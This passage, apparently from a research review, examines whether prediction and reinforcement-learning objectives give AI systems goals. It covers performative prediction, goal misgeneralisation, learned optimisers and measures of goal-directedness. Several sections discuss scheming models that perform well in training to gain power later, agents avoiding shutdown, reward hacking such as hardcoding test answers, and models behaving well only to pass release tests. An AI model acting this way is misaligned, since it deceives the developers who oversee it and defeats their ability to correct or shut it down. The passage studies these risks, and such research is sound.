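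A larger gap in the argument is that a system can search internally without pursuing outcomes in the world. A translation model that used beam search internally, for example, need not represent anything beyond the text. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, imagine a hospital planning system that generates many plans for an operation and picks the one that a classifier considers least likely to lead to a lawsuit. They argue that more search would lead this system to find plans that fool the classifier, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating, rather than to blackmail the hospital into cancelling surgery.

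Their example depends on a classifier that scores superficial features of plans. A system that predicted and scored the consequences of its outputs would be more worrying, but training on fixed labels gives a model no reason to do this. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that they assume internal search leads to coherent objectives.

### Imitating people who have goals

Training on text written by people may give a model goals that the labels do not supply. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that predicting human behaviour might require a process resembling human judgement, including motives for choosing one thing over another. Suppose a transcript shows a seller asking £900 for a piano, then £860, then £840. A model that estimates the lowest price the seller would accept can predict the next offer better than one that uses only how common each number is in such transcripts. The loss has no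 term for selling pianos, but the model lowers it by inferring what the seller wants and what someone with that aim would say.

The "simulators" account, which is popular on AI safety forums, holds that this does not give the model a goal of its own. The account compares a base model to the laws of physics. The model learns the regularities that govern how text continues, and the characters in the text, called simulacra, behave according to those regularities. The same model portrays the seller in one line and the buyer, who wants a lower price, in the next. If it favoured a high price, it would predict the buyer's offers less accurately and its loss would rise. A base model can therefore contain detailed mechanisms for pursuing goals without favouring any outcome itself.

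This is a fair description of what pre-training selects for, but the comparison with physics fails in one respect. Unlike a simulated storm, a simulated plan can affect the real world if someone carries it out. Suppose a scaffold gives a base model the opening of a story about a ruthless fund manager, sends the character's orders to a real stock exchange, and adds the resulting prices to the story. The character will change tactics when prices move, because a competent manager would. The combined system then chooses outputs for their later effects and adjusts to circumstances, and other traders lose real money to it.

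A defender of the account can reply that the goal comes from the prompt and that another prompt would replace it. Such a goal is easier to remove than one stored in the parameters, but this helps with control only if the people running the system can tell which character the text will lead the model to play. Belrose and Pope, who are sceptical of hidden goals, regard it as an open question which of the many contradictory patterns in the training data will prevail in unfamiliar situations or during long runs in an agent loop. In such a loop the model also continues a log of its own work, and a long log full of setbacks and threats of replacement might resemble a story in which the machine resists.

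### Predictions that change the data

A model trained on fixed data cannot lower its loss by changing the world, but few developers train only once. People act on a model's outputs, and the results become data for its successor. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about. They replace the single fixed distribution of supervised learning with D(θ), the distribution of data that results when people use a model with parameters θ. The performative risk of a model is its expected loss on the data it brings about:

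PR(θ) = E[loss(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

Ordinary retraining does not minimise this quantity. Developers collect data produced under the current model θₜ, treat those data as fixed, and fit the next model to them:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises E[loss(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θₜ)

If retraining returns the same model, the model is performatively stable.

Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a bank that charges applicants more interest if it expects them to default, which makes default more likely. Their formulas for a biased coin can quantify this effect. Suppose that 60% of a group of applicants would default at a neutral interest rate, and that each percentage point by which the bank's forecast exceeds 50% adds 0.3 points to the true default rate. A forecast of 60% raises the true rate to 63%. The bank retrains and forecasts 63%, and the rate rises to 63.9%. Further rounds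 bring both numbers to about 64.3%, where retraining no longer changes the forecast. The forecast is now accurate, but about 4.3 points of the default rate exist only because the bank acts on its forecasts.

Retraining never selected the model for causing defaults, because each round only fitted the most recent data, which already reflected the effects of earlier forecasts. Minimising performative risk, by contrast, would reward the model for pushing borrowers towards default. With squared error as the loss, the bank's best forecast would be 75%, which would raise the true default rate to 67.5%. This forecast is wrong by 7.5 percentage points, yet the average squared error falls from 0.2296 to 0.2250 because outcomes are easier to predict when their probability is further from 50%.

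Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable model if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped with a single lowest point) and the data respond only mildly to changes in the model. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that convergence holds more generally, for any online learning algorithm whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight. But a stable model is not necessarily a good one. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which methods for finding stable models converge to the highest possible performative risk.

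Some writers on AI safety extend this reasoning to language models. Suppose a model produces an unusually clear explanation of a formula, and readers copy it into papers and web pages. The next model trains on those pages, and training strengthens whatever computation reproduces the explanation. Over many rounds, retraining would favour computations whose output spreads, and the world's text would become more like what the models tend to write, even if the models intended nothing.

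The selection comes entirely from readers' taste. Suppose 20% of human explanations use a certain analogy and the model reproduces that share. If readers republish explanations with the analogy three times as often as the others, it appears in 43% of the republished text. If republished text makes up a fifth of the next training set and the original human text makes up the rest, the analogy's share rises to 24.6%, and further rounds bring it to about 26.4%. Chain letters also spread because readers choose to copy them, and they have no goals.

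The loop could still make models more manipulative, because the next model learns to write persuasively from persuasive text that has spread widely. But this gives the model a habit of persuasion without a goal that persuasion serves. Developers select more directly for successfully steering events when they keep whichever deployed model's forecasts came true, a practice that consequence invariance forbids.

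### Many goals fit the same training record

Even without a feedback loop, training does not determine what a system will do in situations absent from its training. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) defines the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions under which the trained agent's action is the best one in every state it visited during training. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so the set includes both a reward for reaching the coin and a reward for reaching the end.

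Krakovna and Kramar then consider an agent in a new situation, where it can either accept shutdown or carry on. Suppose that carrying on lets it reach three rooms and stay in any of them indefinitely, and that the discount factor is 0.9. A reward collected at every step is then worth ten times as much as the same reward collected once (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10), and the agent collects the shutdown reward only once. If the agent's goal assigns a reward of 50 to shutdown and 1, 2 and 3 to the rooms, the agent accepts shutdown, because the best room is worth only 30.

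Swapping the 50 with the value of any one room makes that room worth 500, and the agent then refuses to shut down. The agent never saw these states in training, so the altered goal fits the training record as well as the original. Each goal under which the agent accepts shutdown therefore has three counterparts under which it refuses, so at least three quarters of the goals in the set lead the agent to avoid shutdown. With n such rooms, this minimum fraction is n/(n + 1).

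To turn this fraction into a probability, Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns a goal and that each goal in the set is equally likely to be the one it learns. They also assume finitely many states and actions, no negative rewards, a high discount factor, and a new situation from which the agent cannot return to any state it visited in training. They present these assumptions as simplifications to relax in later work.

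The assumption of equal chances is especially hard to justify. The exchange treats the value of each unseen state as independent of what the agent has learned, but a neural network evaluates new states by the features they share with old ones. An agent that learned to value coins will probably value a coin in a new room, and will not assign that value to an empty room simply because doing so is consistent with the training record.

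In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) applies similar reasoning to long-term goals. He defines the episode as the period over which training pressures a model to optimise, which may be longer than what developers call an episode. Training penalises a goal that extends beyond the episode only if the goal leads the model to sacrifice reward within the episode. Suppose a model wants a certain company to own as many factories as possible in ten years. If it understands that scoring well will keep it in use and give it influence later, it may score as well as a model that simply wants to do the task. Carlsmith calls a model that performs well in training to gain power later a schemer. He argues that a very wide range of long-term goals would motivate scheming, whereas the other goals that produce good performance are much more specific.

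Carlsmith also gives reasons to doubt that models will scheme. A schemer has to do extra reasoning, which may lower its reward, and performing well may not protect its goal, because training continues to change the model. He compares this to a person who stacks bricks in a desert for a million years to earn money for charity. A machine constantly adjusts the person's brain to make them stack better, and they may end up caring about bricks. He puts the probability of scheming at about 25%, but only for a somewhat better-than-human model that already pursues goals coherently, understands its own situation, and has trained on varied, long, real-world tasks. Because he assumes goal-directedness from the start, his estimate does not support the claim that prediction or classification produces it.

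Belrose and Pope reject the step from "more goals of this kind fit" to "training will probably produce one". They show that the same reasoning leads to a false conclusion about ordinary learning. There are 100 million possible addition problems with two numbers of up to four digits, and one experiment trained a network on 992 of them. Almost every function that fits those 992 answers gets most of the others wrong, so if we judged by counting functions, we would expect the network to fail on new problems, but such networks generalise. Ordinary training finds good solutions even though bad ones are within reach. Other researchers deliberately trained classifiers that were almost perfect on the training data but near chance on new data, and these lay close in parameter space to the solutions that ordinary training finds.

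Belrose and Pope conclude that one cannot assign equal probability to every solution, and they put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a 2026 forum post, makes the same point with Bertrand's paradox. The probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of an inscribed equilateral triangle is 1/3, 1/2 or 1/4, depending on whether one picks the chord's endpoints, its distance from the centre or its midpoint at random. Likewise, a "random goal" has no definite probability until someone specifies how training samples goals. The post still treats counting as some evidence, but as weaker evidence the further the count is from how training works.

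Commenters on Belrose and Pope's essay replied that one should weight solutions by simplicity. Simple functions correspond to more settings of a network's parameters, which would explain why networks learn addition, but the simplest goal that fits the training record may not be the intended one. The comparison with addition is also imperfect, because a network that has only memorised its training problems fails on ordinary test questions, whereas a competent schemer would pass them. Good test scores are therefore weak evidence against scheming. Even so, one cannot conclude from the number of compatible goals that scheming is likely without knowing which goals gradient descent favours, and neither the 25% nor the 0.1% estimate rests on a measurement of this.

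### Whether reward becomes the goal

In reinforcement learning, it may seem obvious that a successful system will want reward. Some alignment researchers dispute this by looking at what reward does in policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly. After the system takes action a in state s, the parameters change in proportion to

G × ∇ ln π(a | s)

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to the action and G is the return. The gradient ∇ ln π points in the direction that makes the action more probable, and the return determines how far the parameters move, or reverses the movement if it is negative. The system itself need not observe the return or represent it.

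Suppose a person presses a button to reward a cleaning robot whenever it puts litter in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever led to that action, such as recognising litter and reaching for it. If the robot has never pressed the button or considered doing so, no update has reinforced the idea of pressing it. The robot might end up caring about clean floors and see no reason to press the button, even after learning what the button does. The objection accepts that a system could come to want reward, but denies that this follows from the definition of reinforcement learning.

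On this view, a system seeks reward if it reliably chooses reward over completing the task when it can't have both. Most observed reward hacking, such as a coding model writing the expected test answers directly into its program, does not clearly meet this standard. Rewriting the reward function would be stronger evidence. Anthropic trained a model on tasks that invited increasingly serious shortcuts and then gave it the chance to rewrite the function. It did so in far fewer than 1% of trials.

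The objection does not cover systems such as R-Max that calculate future rewards in order to plan. It also applies less easily to a language model than to a robot, because the language model has read about reinforcement learning before it receives any reward. The model can therefore think "this answer will score well" early in training, and if a high score follows, that thought can become more frequent. Pre-training may even have taught the model that advanced AI systems are supposed to seek reward. Proponents of the objection now concede that these facts make reward-seeking more likely than they had believed.

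Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that a model could perform well in training by pursuing any of several aims, and that reward on the current episode is only one of them. A model might instead seek a high return for the particular action it is taking, or seek to influence deployment regardless of the reward it receives. Each of these is a single aim that applies in every context. A schemer, by contrast, has to reason that performing well serves some further purpose, and training might remove this reasoning if it never improves the score.

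Some of these aims would be difficult to distinguish during training. Language models typically receive a single undiscounted score, and in that case a model that seeks a high return for each action behaves exactly like one that seeks reward on the episode. The two can behave differently when rewards arrive at several points, because an action's return excludes any reward that came before it. Redwood Research suggests that seeking a high return for each action might be the safer aim, since a model could hardly take over the world with one action.

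A model that seeks deployment would be harder to detect than one that seeks immediate reward. Redwood Research proposes "honest tests", in which developers truthfully offer a model control over its own training inside an isolated environment. A model that wants immediate reward should accept if it believes the offer, but one that wants deployment may refuse because its developers could withdraw it for misbehaving. Developers who reject every model that accepts may therefore end up keeping one that seeks deployment.

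Redwood Research stresses that these types are idealised and that none is certain to arise. It mentions signs of similar motives in some current models, but its argument is mainly conceptual. The danger from filtering models does not depend on a reward function. Developers also choose between versions of a predictor, and the same filter would favour a version that behaved well in tests only in order to be released, even though its training loss did not reward release.

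## Experiments with small models

Researchers can give a small model an opportunity to steer later events, vary how they train it, and count how often it takes the opportunity. The behaviour of a learner with two parameters is weak evidence of how a large model behaves, but it can show which part of a training set-up selects for steering.

### Present, hidden, revealed and pursued incentives

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies cases where a learner's outputs change the data it later receives. For example, a news site that predicts what its users will click can become more accurate by learning to predict the same users better, or by driving away the users whose clicks are hard to predict.

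In their terms, an incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve performance. It is revealed to a learner if the learner would come to behave that way more often than chance, given enough capacity and training, and hidden otherwise. A learner pursues the incentive if it actually behaves that way. On the news site, the incentive to drive users away is present whenever some users are easier to predict than others. A training method that ignores effects on the user base hides this incentive. A method that also compares results over a longer period may reveal it, though the learner may still not pursue it if working out which articles repel which users is too hard.

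This last possibility makes failures to steer hard to interpret, so Krueger and colleagues designed tests simple enough that a learner should pursue any incentive revealed to it.

### A bad prediction that pays off later

In the supervised test, the learner receives no inputs and predicts two random numbers at every step. Both average zero, and the second always has a variance of 1. The first is exactly zero if the learner's previous prediction for the second number was above 0.5; otherwise it also varies.

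Suppose the first number's variance is also 1 when it varies. The honest prediction is zero for both numbers, with an expected squared error of 1 + 1 = 2 per step. If the learner instead keeps predicting just above 0.5 for the second number, its expected squared error on that number rises to 1 + 0.5² = 1.25, but it makes no error on the first number after the first step. The steering prediction therefore has a total error of 2.25 at the first step and 1.25 at each later step. Over ten steps this adds up to 13.5, compared with 20 for honest predictions.

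Gradient descent moves each prediction towards the number that has just appeared, which is zero on average. The calculation does not include the next step. Krueger and colleagues found that learners trained this way almost never steered.

They then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel. After each fixed interval of steps, it replaces the worst 20% of learners with copies of the best 20% and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. The method ranked learners by their loss at the last step of the interval. Learners that had drifted above 0.5 tended to have a lower loss by then and so be copied. Krueger and colleagues report curves rather than one overall failure rate, but large populations often failed the test. Failures were more common with shorter intervals, which allow more rounds of copying, and with larger populations, which are more likely to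 contain an unusual learner.

The loss function was the same throughout, so the steering came from the copying. Consequence invariance would rule out this kind of selection. But the learner is only a pair of adjustable numbers and cannot represent a goal. It also would not count as an agent by Butlin's account, because it has no inputs to respond to.

### A prisoner's dilemma against one's past self

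The second test uses reinforcement learning with a discount factor of zero, so only the immediate reward should matter. At each step the system cooperates or defects, and the reward also depends on its previous choice:

| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always gains 0.5 immediately and loses 1 at the next step. A system that always defects earns −0.5 per step, and one that always cooperates earns 0. Here defecting counts as passing the test, because making a system short-sighted is meant to give it no reason to influence the future.

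A simple policy-gradient method passed the test, but adding population-based training often produced cooperation. Krueger and colleagues suspected two causes and tested them separately. The first was that the outer loop optimises over a longer period. Cooperation appeared when they replaced population-based training with an outer loop that maximised total reward over several steps, but disappeared when that loop maximised reward over only one step.

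Population-based training produced cooperation even with one-step intervals, which the longer period cannot explain. The second cause is that a system that cooperates now probably also cooperated last time, so cooperators are usually in the better row of the table. Selecting systems by their current reward can therefore favour cooperators, although cooperating never raises the current reward.

The same correlation can mislead Q-learning without any outer loop. Krueger and colleagues ran Q-learning 30 times with a discount factor of zero and occasional random actions. In 10 runs the system cooperated most of the time, and its estimated values for both actions were near −0.07. In the others it learned to defect, with estimates of about −0.45 for defecting and −0.92 for cooperating. Most rewards recorded for cooperating were 0 because they came during stretches of cooperation, and most recorded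 for defecting were −0.5 because they came during stretches of defection. The cooperation persisted in runs of 50,000 steps.

However, Q-learning failed only from a special start, in which Krueger and colleagues set the initial state to "cooperate" and gave the system an artificial memory of having defected for a reward of −0.5. Without such a start, the system always learned to defect. A discount factor of zero therefore does not guarantee short-sighted behaviour, but one failure in three is not an estimate of how often Q-learning fails in ordinary use.

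### Context swapping and a simulated news site

As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues tried context swapping, which rotates learners among several copies of the environment. A learner that accepted a loss now would usually pass the later benefit to another, so it lost most of its advantage when the outer loop compared learners. Context swapping reduced steering in both tests to nearly the level seen without population-based training, and it stopped Q-learning from settling on cooperation. The main exception was a population of ten learners with one-step intervals, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

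It did not work on a simulated news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, and a small network trained to predict clicks chooses the top article. Seeing an article makes that type of user more interested in similar ones. The type's loyalty to the site also rises or falls depending on how much the top article interests them, and loyal types visit more often.

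Over 20 trials, population-based training improved accuracy faster than ordinary training. It also changed the user base faster, and changed users' interests both faster and more overall. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user remained. Some shift was inevitable because Krueger and colleagues built it into the simulation, so the relevant result is the difference between the two methods. At accuracies below 60%, population-based training caused less shift than ordinary training. The overall pattern appeared only when the initial mix of users was fairly even and their loyalty changed faster than their interests.

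Context swapping barely affected the shift under population-based training and hampered learning under ordinary training. Krueger and colleagues think the method is unsuitable here because the copies of the site diverge as their users change, so predictions that suit one copy may not suit another. Real groups of users would probably diverge too.

### Why a good predictor can be a poor agent

The opposite experiment takes a model trained only to predict and has it play the moves it predicts. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes two reasons why such an agent may play worse than the people it imitates, even if it predicts as well as possible.

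In auto-suggestive delusion, a model treats its own action as evidence of something that only the original actor knew. Suppose a trader with private information buys just before a share price rises and sells just before it falls. The records omit the private information, but every trade in them makes a profit. A model trained on these records correctly predicts that the trader's purchases will be profitable. If the model then has to choose whether to buy or sell, it has only an even chance of being right, but it still predicts a profit. Similarly, a language model might guess that someone called Maxwell wrote a paper and then treat the name as established because it appears in the text.

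Douglas and colleagues demonstrated this with a padlock of 15 switches. Ten switches had the same correct setting in every game, while the other five had a random setting that only the experts in the training data knew. A small transformer trained on the experts' games learned to predict that the lock would open once an expert had flipped the last switches, and it made the same prediction after its own guesses. Douglas and colleagues measured the gap between its predictions and the true probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two agree. A prediction that an event is certain when its true probability is one in four gives a divergence of 1.39.

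The model's score was also 1.39. After the model was trained further on its own attempts, labelled with whether the lock had opened, the score fell to 0.18. Its success rate rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%, so the further training mainly made the model's estimate of its chances more realistic. A model trained only on random attempts opened the lock less than 0.1% of the time.

The other problem, predictor-policy incoherence, occurs when a model chooses an action as if a less competent player would make the later moves. In a game by Douglas and colleagues, a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win. Starting with a heart wins half the time, whatever follows, and any other sequence loses. If players choose at random, 1/8 of them play three diamonds and win, and 1/4 start with a heart and win, so only a third of the winners started with a diamond.

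A model trained on these games and asked to play like a winner will start with a diamond only a third of the time. It chooses this better opening so rarely because most players in the data who started with a diamond wasted it. The model would not waste it, because every winner who started with a diamond chose two more, and the model would do the same.

### Retraining a model on its own games

Both problems arise because the training data come from someone else. If the model trains on its own games, its actions no longer appear alongside private information that it lacks, and the later moves in the data are the ones it would make itself. In the card game, each round of retraining on the model's own winning games doubles the odds that it starts with a diamond:

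| Player | Starts with a diamond | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| Random players | 50% | 37.5% |
| First model | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| After one retraining | 50% | 75% |
| After two | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| After three | 80% | 90% |

Douglas and colleagues prove that this process converges to an optimal policy in any finite game that ends in a win or a loss, if the first model gives every action a nonzero probability.

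In another experiment, researchers trained a small transformer on all 255,168 possible games of noughts and crosses and then had it play as a winner against a random opponent. Counting a draw as half a win, it scored 0.71 when it went first. Two rounds of retraining on its own games raised the score to 0.83. Measured incoherence fell from 4.48 to 4.05 and then rose to 4.63. This does not contradict the theorem, which guarantees only that incoherence vanishes in the limit.

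The goal in these experiments comes from outside the model, as it does when a prompt sets a character. Here it comes from a label that marks the game to be continued as a win. But retraining on successful games selects actions for their results, even though each update still uses the next-token loss. A predictor's weakness as an agent therefore offers little lasting protection if its users can collect its successes and train on them. Douglas and colleagues suggest preserving such weaknesses in large models to make the models easier to oversee, but they have tested their analysis only in small games.

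### A learning algorithm inside a predictor

Hubinger and colleagues argued that training favours internal search when a system meets many situations that each need a different response. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023), von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues created a prediction task of this kind for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. In the simplest version, each sequence has its own fixed matrix, which turns each observation into the next, with some random noise. Memorising one matrix is therefore useless, and the network has to infer the rule from the sequence so far. Training minimises only the squared error of the next prediction.

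The researchers proposed that the network learns to fit its own small model, Φ, to each sequence by gradient descent. It would do so by reducing

L(Φ) = ½ × sum of (next observation − Φ × current observation)²

Suppose the sequence is 1, 2, 4, so the rule is to double each number. Starting from Φ = 0 with a step size of 0.1, the first step of gradient descent gives Φ = 1 and predicts that the next number is 4. The second step gives 1.5 and predicts 6, the third gives 1.75 and predicts 7, and further steps approach the right answer, 8. A transformer would make these adjustments in the temporary activity of successive layers, while its trained parameters stay fixed.

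The clearest evidence comes from a network with a single simplified attention layer, whose trained parameters carried out one step of gradient descent almost exactly. In a deeper simplified network, 16 numbers could replace the 3,200 parameters of each attention head with almost no loss of accuracy. Standard three-layer and seven-layer transformers improved over the course of a sequence almost exactly as three and seven steps, respectively, of a refined version of gradient descent would.

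The trained transformers could also learn a new task, predicting labels from a list of worked examples, but at first they did so inefficiently. They had learned to pair every observation with the one after it, so they also paired each label with the next, unrelated question. An algorithm learned in training can therefore rely on assumptions that are false for a new task.

This is laboratory evidence that next-token prediction can produce a learned optimiser, but not evidence of a goal about the world. The internal objective measures errors on observations the network has already received, and the internal search adjusts Φ to reduce them. Nothing in this process would lead the network to prefer a future that is easier to predict. Von Oswald and colleagues also caution that researchers still need to study the phenomenon outside such controlled tasks.

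*On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proves that a one-layer linear transformer trained to predict sequences learns to perform one step of gradient descent if the sequences' starting points satisfy a certain condition. The learned optimiser recovers the true distribution only under a stronger condition, so training can produce an optimiser that does not solve its task well.

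*MesaNet* (2025) tests language models trained on up to 50 billion tokens that include a layer designed to do this kind of fitting. At every model size, these models had the best or second-best average score on tests of recalling information from the context. This suggests that the computation is useful for language, but the designers built it in, so the result does not show that ordinary language models learn it.

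### The agent that ran past the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent trained on 100,000 levels of CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs from left to right past enemies and obstacles. The only reward was 10 points for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but appears to pursue something other than what earned the reward.

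The agent might have learned to run right, or to reach the wall where the coin always stood. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues let the character pass through the wall. It kept running right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. The network also estimates future reward, which guides its training. This estimate was highest just before the wall and hardly depended on whether a coin was visible. The network had therefore learned one substitute for the coin in choosing actions (moving right) and another in estimating reward (being near the wall).

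Running right is weak evidence of a goal, because a habit of moving right and jumping over obstacles would produce much the same behaviour. Two other experiments are harder to explain this way. In one, an agent trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner. In new mazes it went to that corner and ignored cheese elsewhere, although each maze required a different route. In the other, an agent had to collect keys to open chests and received a reward only for opening chests. It trained where keys were scarce, and when the researchers made keys plentiful, it went out of its way to collect keys it could not use.

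These agents have goals in the behavioural sense because they pursue places or objects, but those goals concern only the very small world of the game. Langosco and colleagues say that they do not demonstrate learned optimisation, and the agents may do no internal search at all. The laboratory evidence for learned optimisers therefore comes from different systems than the evidence for misdirected goals.

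Langosco and colleagues also tested a formal measure of goal-directedness. It compares how well a path through a grid fits an agent heading for some destination with how well it fits a device following a fixed rule about how to act beside each kind of square. The measure gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the wrong destination came from an agent, but only 0.07 for the path of a system that had lost its way. The researchers constructed these paths themselves, so the test checks the measure but does not show how trained networks work. They add that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

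### Training data, objectives and the order of training

The agent's preference for the end of the level was easy to change. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the CoinRun result and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each training level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. However, success rates need a baseline for comparison, because an agent running right often hits the coin by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a retrained agent got the coin in 59.1% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.5%. According to the paper, better avoidance of hazards could explain the difference.

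Such fixes require the designer to know which situations are missing from training. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, changed the objective instead. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average return over a fixed set of training levels. Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of the mazes, and reaching it earns a reward of 1. An agent that always goes to the corner loses only 0.01 on average, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible score could produce such an agent. If the cheese were never in the corner, the same agent would earn nothing.

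The alternative objective minimises the maximum expected regret, where regret is how much worse the agent does than the best possible policy. An adversary chooses the levels where the current agent's regret is highest. For the agent that heads for the corner, the adversary would choose only mazes with cheese elsewhere, raising the regret from 0.01 to 1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent trained to within some margin of the best score on this objective is within the same margin of optimal on any mixture of the available levels.

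The proof assumes that the adversary can find the revealing levels and that the reward is correct in them. In grid-world experiments, training on randomly chosen levels produced misdirected agents. Current regret-based methods were more robust but also failed sometimes, because they do not always find the policy the theorem describes. These results are direct evidence that the choice of objective affects which goal an agent appears to pursue, though both objectives reward actions for their later results.

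Krakovna and Kramar did not establish which of the many goals that fit the training record an agent will learn. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied this question by training 108 agents in small mazes. Each agent earned a reward for reaching an object of a particular colour and shape, and 96 of them then trained on a second object. Brown and Young tested every agent with 276 pairs of objects, including some with colours and shapes it had never seen, and recorded which object it reached first.

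To check whether the choices were coherent, they gave each object a score and assumed that the difference between two objects' scores determines the odds of an agent choosing one object over the other. Under this assumption, an agent that chooses a red cross over a blue ring 73% of the time, and the blue ring over a black diamond 73% of the time, should choose the red cross over the black diamond 88% of the time. Scores fitted to some of the pairs predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7% of the other pairs, although training had never required the agents to choose between two rewarded objects.

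The preferences also reflected the order of training. Features of the first object kept their value after the second stage, even when the second object lacked them. If both objects shared a feature, its value grew and the agent learned less about the second object's new features. Shape usually mattered more than colour. By contrast, an agent that Langosco and colleagues trained to reach a yellow line favoured colour, choosing a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. The features that guide an agent may therefore depend on details of the network and the images.

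These results are evidence against treating every compatible goal as equally likely, at least for such agents. But an agent could produce them without planning. A network that tends to move towards crosses and, more weakly, towards red things would produce consistent scores without representing any future outcome. Brown and Young predicted the agents' preferences with a model that tracks only how a few such values change during training.

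## Language models compared before and after reinforcement learning

A language model learns from a large amount of text about people and their aims before it receives any reward, whereas an agent trained in a maze learns everything from reward. Developers can save a copy of the language model at each stage of training. Comparing the copies helps to show how each stage affects three things that can change separately: how well the model completes long tasks, what preferences it states, and which goals it picks when nobody assigns one.

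### Measuring goal-directedness

A model that does badly at a task may lack the skill, or it may have the skill and make little use of it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, count only the second as a lack of goal-directedness. Their measure is

GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

where R is the model's average return, R₀ is the return from random actions, and R* is the return the model would get if it made full use of its own abilities. A score of 1 therefore doesn't require a perfect result.

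To estimate R*, they test each ability separately. In one task, the model has to choose two blocks that make the tallest tower from a set of blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but each measurement has a random error of about 10%. They first ask the model to estimate the height of a single block and record its errors. They then simulate a builder that makes errors of this size and always picks the two blocks that seem tallest. Two random blocks make a tower of 15 cm on average. If the simulated builder averages 17 cm and the model averages 16 cm, the model scores 0.5 because its gain over random choice is half the builder's.

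Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring of 2025, and most scored below 1 on at least some tasks. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was only one step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and then built a poor tower. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the scores reflect a fairly stable property. But the scores cover only the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may also have trained the models to keep their answers short, which would conflict with measuring the blocks carefully.

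Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, avoid having to name the goal. They ask whether a policy looks more like one built to earn some reward or like one picked at random:

G = P(policy | built for a random reward) / P(policy | picked at random)

If both kinds of policy are equally common to begin with, G equals p / (1 − p), where p is the probability that the policy was built for a reward. If a classifier's estimate of p is 90%, G is 9. In simulated worlds with ten states and four actions, the best clue to which kind a policy was came from how often it stayed in the same state. A random policy stays in at least a quarter of the states on average, whereas a policy built for a reward tends to stay only where doing so is rewarded.

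Xu and Rivera also fine-tuned copies of the language model LLaMA-2-7B. They computed the loss on every token of a text for some copies and on one random token for others, as a rough equivalent of frequent and rare rewards. A classifier that read the models' internal activity could distinguish the two groups, even after training on a second set of maths problems. This is weak evidence about goals, because a loss on one token of a fixed text does not reward steering towards a goal any more than a loss on every token does. The classifier may have detected only how many tokens counted towards the loss.

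### Reading a model's map of its surroundings

A system can also head for a goal and miss it because it has a poor picture of where it is. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied this possibility with GPT-OSS-20B, a post-trained model from OpenAI. The model saw a grid drawn in text and had to walk to a goal square, one move at a time. Their main behavioural measure is

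accuracy = number of optimal moves / number of moves

where an optimal move lies on a shortest route. Accuracy fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids (7 × 7) to 78.7% on the largest (15 × 15).

Arghal and colleagues then trained a small network, called a probe, to predict the content of each square from the model's internal activity just before it began to reason. The probe got about 70% to 75% of the squares right, and its best guess for the goal's position was less than two squares off on average. Judged by the shortest routes on the map formed by these predictions, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal, as were 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid. The researchers take this as evidence that many of the mistakes came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than from a failure to pursue the goal.

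The second figure is less striking than it seems because on an open grid two of the four directions often lead closer to the goal, so even a random move has a good chance of being optimal. It is also uncertain whether the model uses the map at all. Altering the model's internal activity changed its moves only when the researchers altered every layer at once.

One test by Arghal and colleagues resembles the case of Langosco and colleagues' agent, which collected keys it could not use. GPT-OSS-20B always fetched the key when it opened a door on the way to the goal. After they removed the door, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from text that keys usually help players progress in games. If so, a language model can be drawn towards things that neither the prompt nor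 any reward in the task gives it a reason to seek.

None of these three studies compares a base model with the same model after reinforcement learning, but some studies of competence do.

### Base models working as agents

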